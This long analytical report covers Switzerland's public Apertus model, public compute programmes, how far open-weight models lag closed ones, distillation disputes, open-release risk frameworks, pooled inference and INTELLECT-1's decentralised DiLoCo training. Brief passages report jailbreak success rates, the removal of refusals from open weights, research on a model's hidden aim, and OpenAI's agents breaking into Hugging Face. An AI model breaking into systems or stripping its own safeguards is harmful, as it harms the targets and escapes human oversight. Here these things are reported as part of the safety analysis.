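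Apertus has become much better at mathematics and programming, but it still trails a Chinese model less than half its size, and that model is well behind the best private models. It is strongest in languages, where it nearly matches Qwen3.5 and is clearly ahead of OLMo 3. Its local knowledge was disappointing, as the 70-billion-parameter base model scored 60.2% on the first version's own test of facts about Switzerland, while an older Qwen model of similar size scored 72.7%.

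Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, blames some of the gap on openness, because a fully open project can't use some data. Openness can't explain the whole gap, since OLMo 3 is also fully open and does better in English with less than half the parameters. The opt-outs removed only 8% of the English text, though that 8% may have included some of the best text. Apertus also uses much of its capacity for languages that OLMo 3 barely covers.

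### Who uses it

In *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, a review for Swissinfo, part of the public broadcaster, Ibrahim (2026) counted more than four million downloads by September. Downloads are a poor measure of use, but Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the project's community work, knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 adapted versions.

The Italian-speaking canton of Ticino is moving its official translation to Apertus. Its migration office handles personal documents in several languages and does not want to send them to a commercial provider. In Basel, the news site Bajour runs the model on its own hardware to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves, according to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Both uses depend more on control over the data than on having the most capable model.

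Other users have been more cautious. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested Apertus in a service that answers residents' questions about the city, but had not used it for any client. Liip told Ibrahim that version 1.5 was better at indicating when it lacked information but still added claims that its sources did not support. Artificialy, a Ticino firm, uses Apertus and likes it, but the firm's Federico Magnolfi estimated that the first version was already about two years behind the best American models at release.

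Until recently, the developers of Apertus hardly knew how people used it. In September, *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) reported that the Swiss company Proton would offer version 1.5 in its chatbot, giving the researchers direct feedback from users for the first time. Companies with hundreds of millions of users get such feedback every day, and a public project may find that as hard to match as their chips. Apertus 2.0 is due in 2027.

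### Bigger public computers

Governments elsewhere have mostly funded computing time for other people's projects instead of their own models. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers access to computers, data and models. In January 2023, the federal task force that designed it asked for $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation started a pilot a year later without that money, using existing government machines and contributions from companies including Nvidia and Microsoft. Depending on these contributions puts NAIRR in a weak position to compete with either company. In 2025 the foundation offered up to $35 million for an organisation to run a permanent version, money that would pay for coordination but not for a large new computer.

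California is at an earlier stage. SB 53, its 2025 frontier AI law, provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would preferably belong to the University of California. The law calls for a consortium to produce a plan by 1 January 2027, but this provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The law sets no budget for the cluster itself.

The European Union has gone much further. By October 2025 it had chosen 19 "AI factories", public supercomputing centres with staff who help researchers and small firms use them. Sieker and colleagues place these centres at level 3 of their scale. The EU also announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", which would be built with private investors and hold about 100,000 advanced chips each. By summer 2025 it had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest.

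Even with chips no faster than those that trained Apertus, one gigafactory could repeat Grok 4's training run in about six months, and newer chips would shorten this considerably. All five together would hold half a million chips. Even if each chip matched two and a half H100s, the total would be 1.25 million H100-equivalents, less than OpenAI alone was using in December 2025. Europe would also divide the computing time among many users, while a company can devote most of its machines to one model.

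Switzerland has already had to make that kind of choice. Halfway through work on Apertus 1.5, an unrelated project needed the whole of Alps for about two weeks, so the Apertus team trained at night and at weekends. Lavrovsky acknowledged to Ibrahim that people disagree about how much public computing time Apertus should get. Training a public model near the frontier would take far more computing time from other science.

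### The same suppliers

Critics can fairly object that a model trained on Nvidia chips does little to free anyone from the companies that dominate AI. Alps also has some chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD, but TSMC makes both companies' chips. A government with its own supercomputer still depends on the same few suppliers for the next one, and on the United States for permission to buy it. In January 2025, the United States issued a rule limiting exports of AI chips to most countries and left Switzerland off its list of 18 exempt allies. It withdrew the rule that May, before the limits took effect, but having a public model would not have protected Switzerland from them.

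Serving the finished model to users brings back dependence on large technology companies. A nonprofit called Public AI runs Apertus for users around the world, and its partners include Intel and Amazon Web Services, whose parent company is one of the five hyperscalers.

Defenders of public AI can reply that these forms of dependence differ in how quickly a supplier can disrupt service. A chip supplier can refuse the next order, but the chips already in Lugano would keep working. A company that sells access to its model can cut off a customer the same day. If Amazon stopped hosting Apertus, someone else could host the same file, and a canton that runs the model on its own machines would be unaffected. Sieker and colleagues don't promise full independence, since they want public institutions to coordinate suppliers rather than replace them all.

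### Does the public decide anything?

Swiss citizens had little say in Apertus, even though it is publicly owned. Researchers chose its size, languages and data rules. They also wrote the Swiss AI Charter, 11 articles on how the model should behave, which draw on constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building. Article 10 requires that humans always keep ultimate control.

They then asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article, on a five-point scale from "always" to "always not". Leaving out neutral answers, an average of 97.3% agreed. Agreement was lowest, at 92.6%, for the article on the limits of professional advice, under which the model should inform people without acting as their doctor or lawyer.

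Hernández-Cano and colleagues take this as evidence that the charter reflects shared Swiss values. The evidence is weak because few people will object to clear answers or preventing harm, and nobody had to choose between two versions of the charter. In a second task, respondents had to rank the articles. They ranked facts and sound reasoning first and collective decision-making, one of the most distinctively Swiss articles, near the bottom. Anthropic, a private company, gave people more influence in its 2023 experiment by letting them write statements as well as vote on them.

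The team also relied on foreign companies' work to train the model on the charter. For sensitive topics, it used Anthropic's Constitutional AI approach, with Alibaba's Qwen3 as the judge. Version 1.5 added a separate stage of training on the charter, but only for the smaller model. The Swiss AI Initiative, the national programme behind Apertus, has said it plans to open the charter to wider participation.

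A public model could also have the opposite problem of too much government influence. A ruling party could press the developers to soften answers about its record, or threaten their budget if they refused. Apertus has some protection because universities run it and it is so open. Outsiders can compare the checkpoints, rebuild the data and look for slanted answers, and a government cannot recall the four million downloads. Openness protects people less when they use a hosted chatbot, because the operator can add its own instructions. It also doesn't protect the next version, which needs new funding and time on a public machine.

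Being able to change the model gives people more practical influence than the survey did. AI Singapore did not have to ask permission to adapt Apertus. *Lia Rumantscha* (2026), an article in the Swiss trade magazine Persönlich, reported in October that Apertus had become much better at translating into Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language. The Romansh language organisation of the same name said its own translation system had helped. Few companies would make such a small language a priority. But using this influence takes engineers or useful data, which ordinary residents don't have.

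### Can a weaker public model restrain a stronger private one?

On price, it can restrain a private firm only as far as it is a usable substitute. Suppose a translation office values a year of a private model at 100, would get 80 from a public one, and would pay 10 to run the public one. The most the company can charge before the office switches is

(100 − 80) + 10 = 30

Without the public model, it could charge up to 100. The limit depends on the task:

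| Value of the public model to the buyer | Most the private firm can charge |
|---|---|
| 95 | 15 |
| 80 | 30 |
| 40 | 70 |
| 10 or less | 100 |

Apertus is probably near the top of this table for translating Ticino's documents and near the bottom for running an AI agent that has to work alone for a day. So it can weaken a company's hold on routine public services without affecting its hold on the most profitable new uses.

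Commercial open-weight models complicate the argument, because the best of them are only months behind the frontier. If the translation office can already run one that is worth 95 at a cost of 10, the private firm can charge no more than 15, and adding Apertus at 80 changes nothing. Apertus's effect on price therefore matters mainly to buyers who can't use the alternatives, perhaps because they need to know what went into the training or distrust a Chinese supplier. Apertus also provides insurance, because if Alibaba stopped publishing weights, a public team that had kept its skills and machines could continue. This is a reason to keep funding a team even in years when its model isn't the best choice for anyone.

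A public model can set a standard for conduct without matching other models on capability. A company that calls it impractical to respect opt-outs across trillions of tokens now has to explain why the university team that built Apertus managed it. The company could answer that its customers want a better model than Apertus, but lawmakers would still know roughly how much training data such a rule would exclude. Apertus has also done fairly well on the public summary of training data that EU law requires. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an outside evaluation, gave the summary 87 out of 100 for transparency and 84 for usefulness, but gave its general information section only 48 for clarity.

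None of this affects a company that keeps its strongest system to itself, which is the case that matters most for a coup. A public counterweight to such a company would have to be close to the frontier, as Sieker and colleagues want. But Imanol Schlag, one of the Swiss team's leaders, said in EPFL's announcement that "Apertus is not about competing with frontier models from private companies."

Safety is also a reason for open models to stay behind the frontier. In a standard test of harmful requests, Xu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 29.1% of the time on the larger Apertus 1.5 and 26.5% on the smaller one, compared with 1.6% on a small Qwen3.5. Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals, so the team made versions that do not refuse and gave them to outside evaluators before release. Xu and colleagues write that the main defence against malicious use is the models' limited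 capability. METR gave a similar reason for thinking the risk from Anthropic's models was low. A fully open model near the frontier would lack that defence, and its makers, unlike Anthropic, could not withdraw it.

A government could build a model closer to the frontier and keep its weights private, but it would give up the outside scrutiny that makes Apertus easy to trust, and citizens would then need auditors for the public model as well.

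The strongest restraint may come from the people who built Apertus. A regulator reading a company's safety report needs staff who know how a training run behaves and which explanations are plausible. Few people outside the companies have trained a model of 70 billion parameters. Switzerland now has a team that has done so, though its largest training run used only about one sixty-fifth of the compute used for Grok 4.

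## Open-weight models: spreading the power to run AI

Most open-weight models come from companies that publish much less than the makers of Apertus did. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of training data that the usual definition of open source requires. But the best of these models are only months behind the frontier, so they give people far more capable AI than any public project has released.

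### What a download includes

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without sending data to the developer. They can also retrain it for a rare language or a specialised job, and the developer can't change or withdraw their copy. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists these benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, and adds that some of its own safety research needs the weights. Customers of closed models can lose access to them, as Anthropic's customers did when the US government made the company withdraw two models in June 2026.

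Many businesses care more about price. When AISI had models carry out a long simulated attack on a company network, a run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, but the model completed less of the attack. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, compared using frontier models for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods".

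Open weights spread the power to run AI much more widely than the power to make it. A user can train the existing weights further, but making the next model takes data, experiments and a great many chips, which stay with the company.

### Fitting a large model into memory

Even the power to run a model depends on having enough memory to hold its weights:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

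Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. At 8 bits each, they take up 2.8 trillion bytes, or 2,800 gigabytes (GB). Rounding each parameter to 4 bits halves that but loses some accuracy.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
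| Apertus 1.5, larger version | 70 billion | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

The model also needs memory for the conversation. A good home computer with 32 GB can run the first of these at 4 bits, and Willison calls 27 billion parameters an excellent size for a laptop. *Sharing Local LLM Experiment*, a post on a software forum, reports that a small GLM model on one such computer could summarise or translate a ten-page document within a minute. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop machine for AI, has 128 GB, according to Callstack's *Agencies or swarms*. Eleven of them could barely hold Kimi K3 at 4 bits.

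A typical rented server has eight H100 chips with 80 GB of memory each, or 640 GB in all. Kimi K3 would need three of these servers at 4 bits and five at 8 bits. At the illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, three servers cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month. A university or a medium-sized company could pay that, but a household could not. Newer chips have more memory, so a single server with eight of Nvidia's B300s could hold the 4-bit version.

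People who want to use a large open model often go through a hosting company. Even Epoch AI used the hosts Fireworks and Together for some of its tests. Customers of a host give up some privacy and can still lose access, but they can move to another host.

### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high on an index of general capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

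The gap depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it has fallen a day further behind every day since. Launch-day figures therefore understate how far behind open models usually are.

Epoch AI avoids this by averaging over many days. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open model with the highest score on its capabilities index and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

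The test for "clearly better" is lenient. Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. If its actual score has to be higher, the gap grows to six months. The rule makes this much difference because the scores are rough. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6, an open model from April, spans 11 points, from 148 to 159, while the average gap between the best open and closed models is 8 points.

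Both methods probably understate the gap. Companies keep some of their best closed models to themselves, and Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more for public tests. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write that the open models struggled even with well-defined tasks, and that the best closed models handled these much better.

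In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a wider gap in hacking and computer defence. The best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

In July, AISI found a gap of four to seven months between open-weight and closed models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Much of the difference from Epoch AI's figure may come from method, since AISI compares release dates while Epoch AI counts back from October. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so by AISI's method it would be only four or five months behind. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found in December that the gap had broadly held. Moonshot's model matched a closed model on three simulated networks five months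 after the closed model's June release.

| What the test measures | Gap | How the testers counted it |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | 3 months | Best open model on 3 December 2026 |
| General capability | 4 months (6 under a stricter rule) | Average, January to May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Best open model in October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 4–7 months | Between release dates, July 2026 |

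Trend lines have been a poor guide to whether the gap is closing. In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and found that the gap would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. Dborin hadn't believed the forecast, and across 18 separate tests the average gap had stayed just under five months.

### If the companies stopped publishing

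If no company published better weights after Kimi K3.1 Pro, the 93-day gap between open models and the frontier would grow by a day each day, reaching about 15 months by December 2027. Everyone would keep the models they had, and those would still translate documents and write code as well as before. But open models would soon lose most of their value as a counterweight to the frontier.

Companies often change their minds about whether to release weights. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Baidu, long committed to closed models, began publishing weights after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has shown signs of moving the other way. Meta argued for openness in 2024, later prepared a closed model, and then said it would eventually offer open versions. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026. A cloud company like Amazon can earn money from hosting a model it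 gives away, so its commitment may last longer than most.

Public teams could not easily take over. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, one of the strongest open models of early 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The larger Apertus 1.5 model took more and still trails a much smaller Chinese model. Moonshot, which developed Kimi, evidently had advantages besides computing power for the final run, such as better data, more experiments or more skill in the later stages of training. Its American rivals say that it also used their models.

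### The dispute over distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competitors. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). Reuters quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington saw distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, 2026).

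In July talks, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a newsletter article by the American researcher Nathan Lambert, credits that model to Moonshot's steady work on data, algorithms, architecture and training environments. Chinese companies have also invented methods that labs elsewhere can copy.

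Both the American accusers and the Chinese companies have a commercial or strategic interest in the answer. Epoch AI's estimate of how much distillation helps is more useful, though Epoch AI calls its evidence patchy. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If distillation cut it threefold, a company with ten times the compute would still have an advantage of more than three to one.

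Distilling a model doesn't take much data. Developers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 model with about 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But a small model can learn only a limited amount this way. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. A developer also has to let its model learn reasoning by trial and error, which copying answers can't fully replace.

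Distillation has probably helped Chinese developers stay close behind the leading companies, but it does not explain everything they have done. It also makes the open models a less independent check on those companies. A company that fears copying can keep its strongest model for internal use or for selected customers, which leaves no answers to copy.

### Easy to inspect, impossible to recall

Outsiders can examine an open-weight model without asking permission. AISI, Epoch AI, Anthropic and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have all tested Z.ai's models this year. CAISI concluded that one of them, GLM-5.2, was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, though it was well behind the strongest closed American models. OpenAI put the main model in METR's inquiry out of investigators' reach, which a developer can't do with a model whose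 weights it has published.

Weights alone may not reveal everything, however. In Marks and colleagues' experiment, the teams that used the weights to find a model's hidden aim also had the training data, which the developers of most open-weight models withhold. Outside testing also tends to come after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published in November by Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, starts from the fact that releasing a model's weights is irreversible, while a company that keeps a model closed can still release it later. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and once one skilled team has done so, it can pass the altered version on to people with no skill. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge a model by the worst that a well-resourced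 group could make it do, and to set a stricter limit on dangerous capabilities for open models than for closed ones.

One proposal sorts models into three zones. Developers may publish the weights of a green model, whose risks stay acceptable even after somebody modifies it. A yellow model calls for a staged or restricted release, perhaps to vetted researchers first, and a red model should stay unreleased. If a model turns out to be red after publication, the developer can do little, and other people have to strengthen their defences. The most durable safeguard in the proposal is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, since users can't easily reactivate knowledge that a model never had, though they can still supply it themselves.

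The framework would be stricter than most current practice, but the developer does the sorting and nobody enforces the result. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of careful release, because Z.ai gave vetted security partners access before the public and published the weights last. Researchers at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, judged the same model harshly. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against protected Claude models. The two accounts are compatible, because a staged release gives defenders time to prepare but still ends with the weights available to everyone.

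Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The gap between open and closed models gives defenders some warning, and AISI treats it as the time they have to fix their systems before anyone can use today's best hacking skills without safeguards. A narrower gap makes open models better rivals to closed ones but shortens this warning.

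Tse and colleagues leave open who is responsible when somebody modifies a published model and does harm with it. Governments have not settled this either. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for examining frontier models so far does not cover open ones. The government's strongest measure, making a company withdraw a model, would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

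### Congress and the Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models. The report's examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

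A Chinese developer cannot cut off an American company that already holds the weights, but the company still depends on that developer for the next version and has to trust a model whose training no outsider saw. The proposed ban would work on federal contractors, whom the government can identify and inspect, but not on a criminal with a downloaded copy. Companies that complied would also lose some capability. By Raschka's figures, replacing Kimi K3.1 Pro with Ergo would set a company back about three months, which many businesses would hardly notice.

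### Groups that pool their machines

People who can't afford a server can combine the computers they have. A language model is a stack of layers, and each machine can hold a few of them. The first machine runs its layers and passes the result to the next, and so on until the last one produces a token. The process repeats for each token. *IntelNav* used this method to run a model of 33 billion parameters on three graphics cards with 8 GB of memory each, none of which could have held it alone.

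The method is slow because every token must pass through every machine. According to *EXO & Swarm Inference*, a set of technical notes, four devices on a local network produce 3 to 5 tokens a second from a model of 70 billion parameters, so a 500-token answer takes about two or three minutes. Each step between machines adds 12 to 30 milliseconds. Kimi K3 at 4 bits would need at least 44 home computers with 32 GB each. The delays would total 0.5 to 1.3 seconds per token, so the same answer would take four to eleven minutes, plus computing time. Over the internet it would usually take longer.

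Those 44 people could instead rent three servers for an hour at about $1.10 each and get their answers much faster. Pooling makes more sense for a group that wants to keep its data off outsiders' machines, but only if the members trust one another. *What If You Never Needed an API Key Again?*, a Conffab talk on software for sharing spare machines, lists trust among the unsolved problems, along with delay and differences in people's hardware.

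Field Station, a small research group in the north-east of England, wanted to learn what pooling is like for ordinary users. It first planned to test a co-operative whose members run AI jobs for one another. Belshaw and Watson (2026) explain in *FIELD STATION experiment #001, revised* that they switched to SwarmLLM, which splits one model across all the devices in a group, because they wanted something smaller that people could experience together. They scheduled an hour-long online session for 15 September to test whether it worked, how slow it was and what work it suited. They promised to publish the results, including any failures, but no account seems to have appeared by early December. Most of the evidence on pooled inference still comes from developers showing that their own software can run a mid-sized model.

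## Training across the internet with approved contributors: INTELLECT-1

People who pool their computers to run a model only have to pass small intermediate results from one machine to the next. Training a model together is much harder, because the machines have to repeatedly synchronise new values for every parameter. In the autumn of 2024, Prime Intellect trained its 10-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-1 over the internet, using hardware from 30 contributors it had approved.

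### What an internet connection allows

In ordinary data parallelism, the machines average their proposed changes after every training step. The time this takes is roughly

exchange time = 2 × parameters × bits per parameter ÷ connection speed

The formula includes a factor of two because each machine has to send a full set of numbers and receive one. At 60 megabits per second and 32 bits per parameter, a ten-minute exchange is enough for a model of about 600 million parameters, less than 1% of the size of the larger Apertus model. Epoch AI used the same formula to calculate its figure of 5,000 years for a model the size of DeepSeek v3.

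*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) gives connection speeds of 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second between contributors, compared with up to 3.2 terabits per second inside a data centre. At 500 megabits per second, exchanging 10 billion 32-bit numbers takes about 21 minutes. The run had roughly 93,000 training steps, so if contributors had exchanged these numbers after every step, the exchanges alone would have taken almost four years.

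### How DiLoCo works

Prime Intellect avoided most of these exchanges with a low-communication method from Google DeepMind called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it from earlier work on training models across separately held data. It repeats the following round:

1. Every peer starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each peer trains its copy alone for H steps, on its own share of the data.
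3. Each peer subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with.
4. The peers average these differences.
5. An "outer optimiser" uses the average to update the shared model, and every peer copies the result.

An optimiser is a rule for deciding how far to move each parameter. Inside each peer, DiLoCo uses AdamW, the usual choice for language models. The outer optimiser works on the average difference, called the pseudo-gradient. A true gradient is the direction in which the model's error rises fastest at one point, whereas the pseudo-gradient combines hundreds of steps by several peers. The outer optimiser still treats it as a gradient, and this works in practice.

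With k peers, and θᵢ for the parameters of peer i at the end of the round, the pseudo-gradient is

Δ = (1/k) × [(θ_old − θ₁) + (θ_old − θ₂) + … + (θ_old − θₖ)]

The simplest outer optimiser then sets

θ_new = θ_old − η × Δ

where η, the outer learning rate, controls the size of the move. Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and two peers finish at 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, so Δ is 0.08. If η is 1, the new value is 0.92, which is just the average of the two peers' values.

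Plain averaging performed poorly in Douillard and colleagues' tests. The version that worked best uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total v of past pseudo-gradients:

v_new = μ × v_old + Δ

θ_new = θ_old − η × (Δ + μ × v_new)

With μ at 0.9 and η at 0.4, the first round moves the parameter by 0.061. If the next round produces the same Δ, the parameter moves by 0.087. The shared model's parameters therefore change faster in directions where the peers' updates keep agreeing, while updates that conflict from one round to the next tend to cancel out.

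Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo by training a model of 150 million parameters with eight peers that communicated every 500 steps. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, which means roughly that the model was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely ones, so lower is better. Ordinary training with the same compute and data reached 15.30 while communicating 500 times as often. Making eight times as many updates one after another lowered perplexity to 14.72 but took eight times as long. Communicating every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. The largest model in these tests had 400 million parameters, so it was unclear whether the method would work as well at 10 billion.

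### Smaller messages and less waiting

DiLoCo reduces the number of exchanges, and quantisation reduces the size of each one by sending each number with fewer bits. For INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect used 8 bits instead of 32. Its software took the range containing nearly all the values, divided it into 256 intervals, and sent only an interval number for each value. The receiving machine replaced that number with the average value in the interval and added at full precision, so that rounding errors did not build up from one addition to the next. Sending a quarter of the bits, and only once every 100 steps instead of at every step, cut the traffic by a factor of 400.

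The peers still had to stop training during each exchange. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) removed most of this wait. It sends a few layers of the model at a time on a staggered schedule, which lowers the peak load on the connection. Peers keep training while an update is in transit, then blend it with what they have learned in the meantime. The method also sends only 4 bits per number, with no measurable loss of quality.

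In their largest comparison, which trained a one-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens, total traffic fell from 4,418 terabytes to 11. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, ordinary training would have taken 1,097 hours and their method 8.75. Both models ended with the same error. These experiments mostly used two peers, so they are better evidence about training across two data centres than across many contributors.

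For the DeepSeek-sized model, exchanging data only every 500 steps and using 4-bit numbers would cut traffic by a factor of 4,000, reducing the 5,000 years to a little over one. That is still slow, and the savings come from tests on far smaller models, but it shows that much of the obstacle came from the standard training method. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1's contributors could have trained a model eight times larger by using 4-bit numbers and sending only the most important quarter of them. A later run that was open to anyone used SparseLoCo, which combines these two savings. A model eight times larger is normally trained on eight times as much data, so INTELLECT-1 could have used 64 times the compute, or about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than half of what the first version of Apertus used.

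### Forty-two days on other people's servers

The main training of INTELLECT-1 ran from 10 October to 22 November 2024 and covered one trillion tokens, or 6 × 10²² FLOP by the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. It started on four nodes, each a server with eight H100 chips, and grew to a maximum of 14 at once, in up to eight data centres in North America, Europe and Asia. The listed contributors include companies such as Hugging Face and people known only by their online names.

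Each node trained alone for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then exchanged updates with the others. The exchange took much longer when the nodes were farther apart.

| Nodes in | Median exchange | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 min 43 s | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 6 min 22 s | 85.6% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 7 min 49 s | 83.0% |

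Jaghouar and colleagues' measurements for the global setup imply that communication took 17% of the total training time, although they write that it took just 2–10%. Even 17% is a modest share for training across three continents, and overlapping communication with training could have hidden much of that time.

The software also had to handle unreliable machines. Each node sent a signal every two seconds, and the software dropped any node that sent none for six seconds. Nodes passed updates around a ring, so the speed of the exchange depended on the slowest link. A background program kept measuring the connections and rearranging the ring to make that link as fast as possible. New nodes joined every few days. Each one copied the current model from another node while all the others waited, which took 30 to 60 minutes. Training could continue after the loss of an occasional node, but when four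 of twelve disappeared at once, it became unstable and Prime Intellect went back to a saved copy.

Home computers could not have taken part. By Douillard and colleagues' count, a DiLoCo peer stores five numbers for each parameter: the parameter itself, two running averages for AdamW, the last shared value, and the outer momentum. At four bytes each, a model with 10 billion parameters needs 200 gigabytes of memory, and one H100 chip has 80. Prime Intellect used servers with eight chips, split the first three numbers among the chips, and kept the last two in the server's ordinary memory. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, one such server costs about $11,500 a month. The whole run would have cost at most $226,000 at that price, compared with $12 million for the main Apertus run. Thirty sponsors could share that bill, but only companies and well-off enthusiasts could afford to contribute.

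Prime Intellect let outsiders inspect much of INTELLECT-1 but kept most of the control. It ran a public dashboard during training and published the weights, intermediate checkpoints, training data and software. The nodes communicated over a private network and reported to a master record of participants. Prime Intellect chose the data and could have ended the run. Contributors could withdraw their servers, which gave them some leverage if several left together, but they had no vote on what the model learned.

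### A model of its size, with complications

Jaghouar and colleagues compared INTELLECT-1 with models of similar size that other developers had trained in data centres. The scores are percentages and are for base models.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | General knowledge (MMLU) | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | School science (ARC-C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 37.5 | 72.3 | 52.1 |
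| MPT-7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 26.8 | 77.4 | 46.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 35.1 | 78.2 | 50.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 46.9 | 81.1 | 56.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 45.3 | 78.6 | 54.1 |

INTELLECT-1 performs roughly as well as Meta's LLaMA-7B, scoring higher on tests of knowledge and science but lower on a test of everyday situations. LLaMA-13B, which took about 30% more compute to train than INTELLECT-1, beats it on all three. INTELLECT-1's score of 37.5% on MMLU, the knowledge test, is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, since each question has four possible answers.

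Jaghouar and colleagues call the results strong evidence that DiLoCo works at this size. The results are good evidence that training remains stable, but much weaker evidence of how much quality the method loses, because nobody trained an equivalent model in a single data centre on the same data. The Meta models date from 2023, and INTELLECT-1 was trained on newer, better-filtered text, which may have hidden some of the loss. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, INTELLECT-1 scores about 98, similar to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, an Alibaba model released around the same time and trained with a similar amount of compute. The open model Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores around 150.

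The chatbot version did better, with its score rising from 8.1% to 38.6% on school mathematics and from 37.5% to 49.9% on general knowledge. These gains came from further training after the decentralised run, and part of that training used the output probabilities of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model 40 times larger. Some of the improvement therefore depended on one of the companies that decentralisation is supposed to make less necessary.

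### What each extra peer costs

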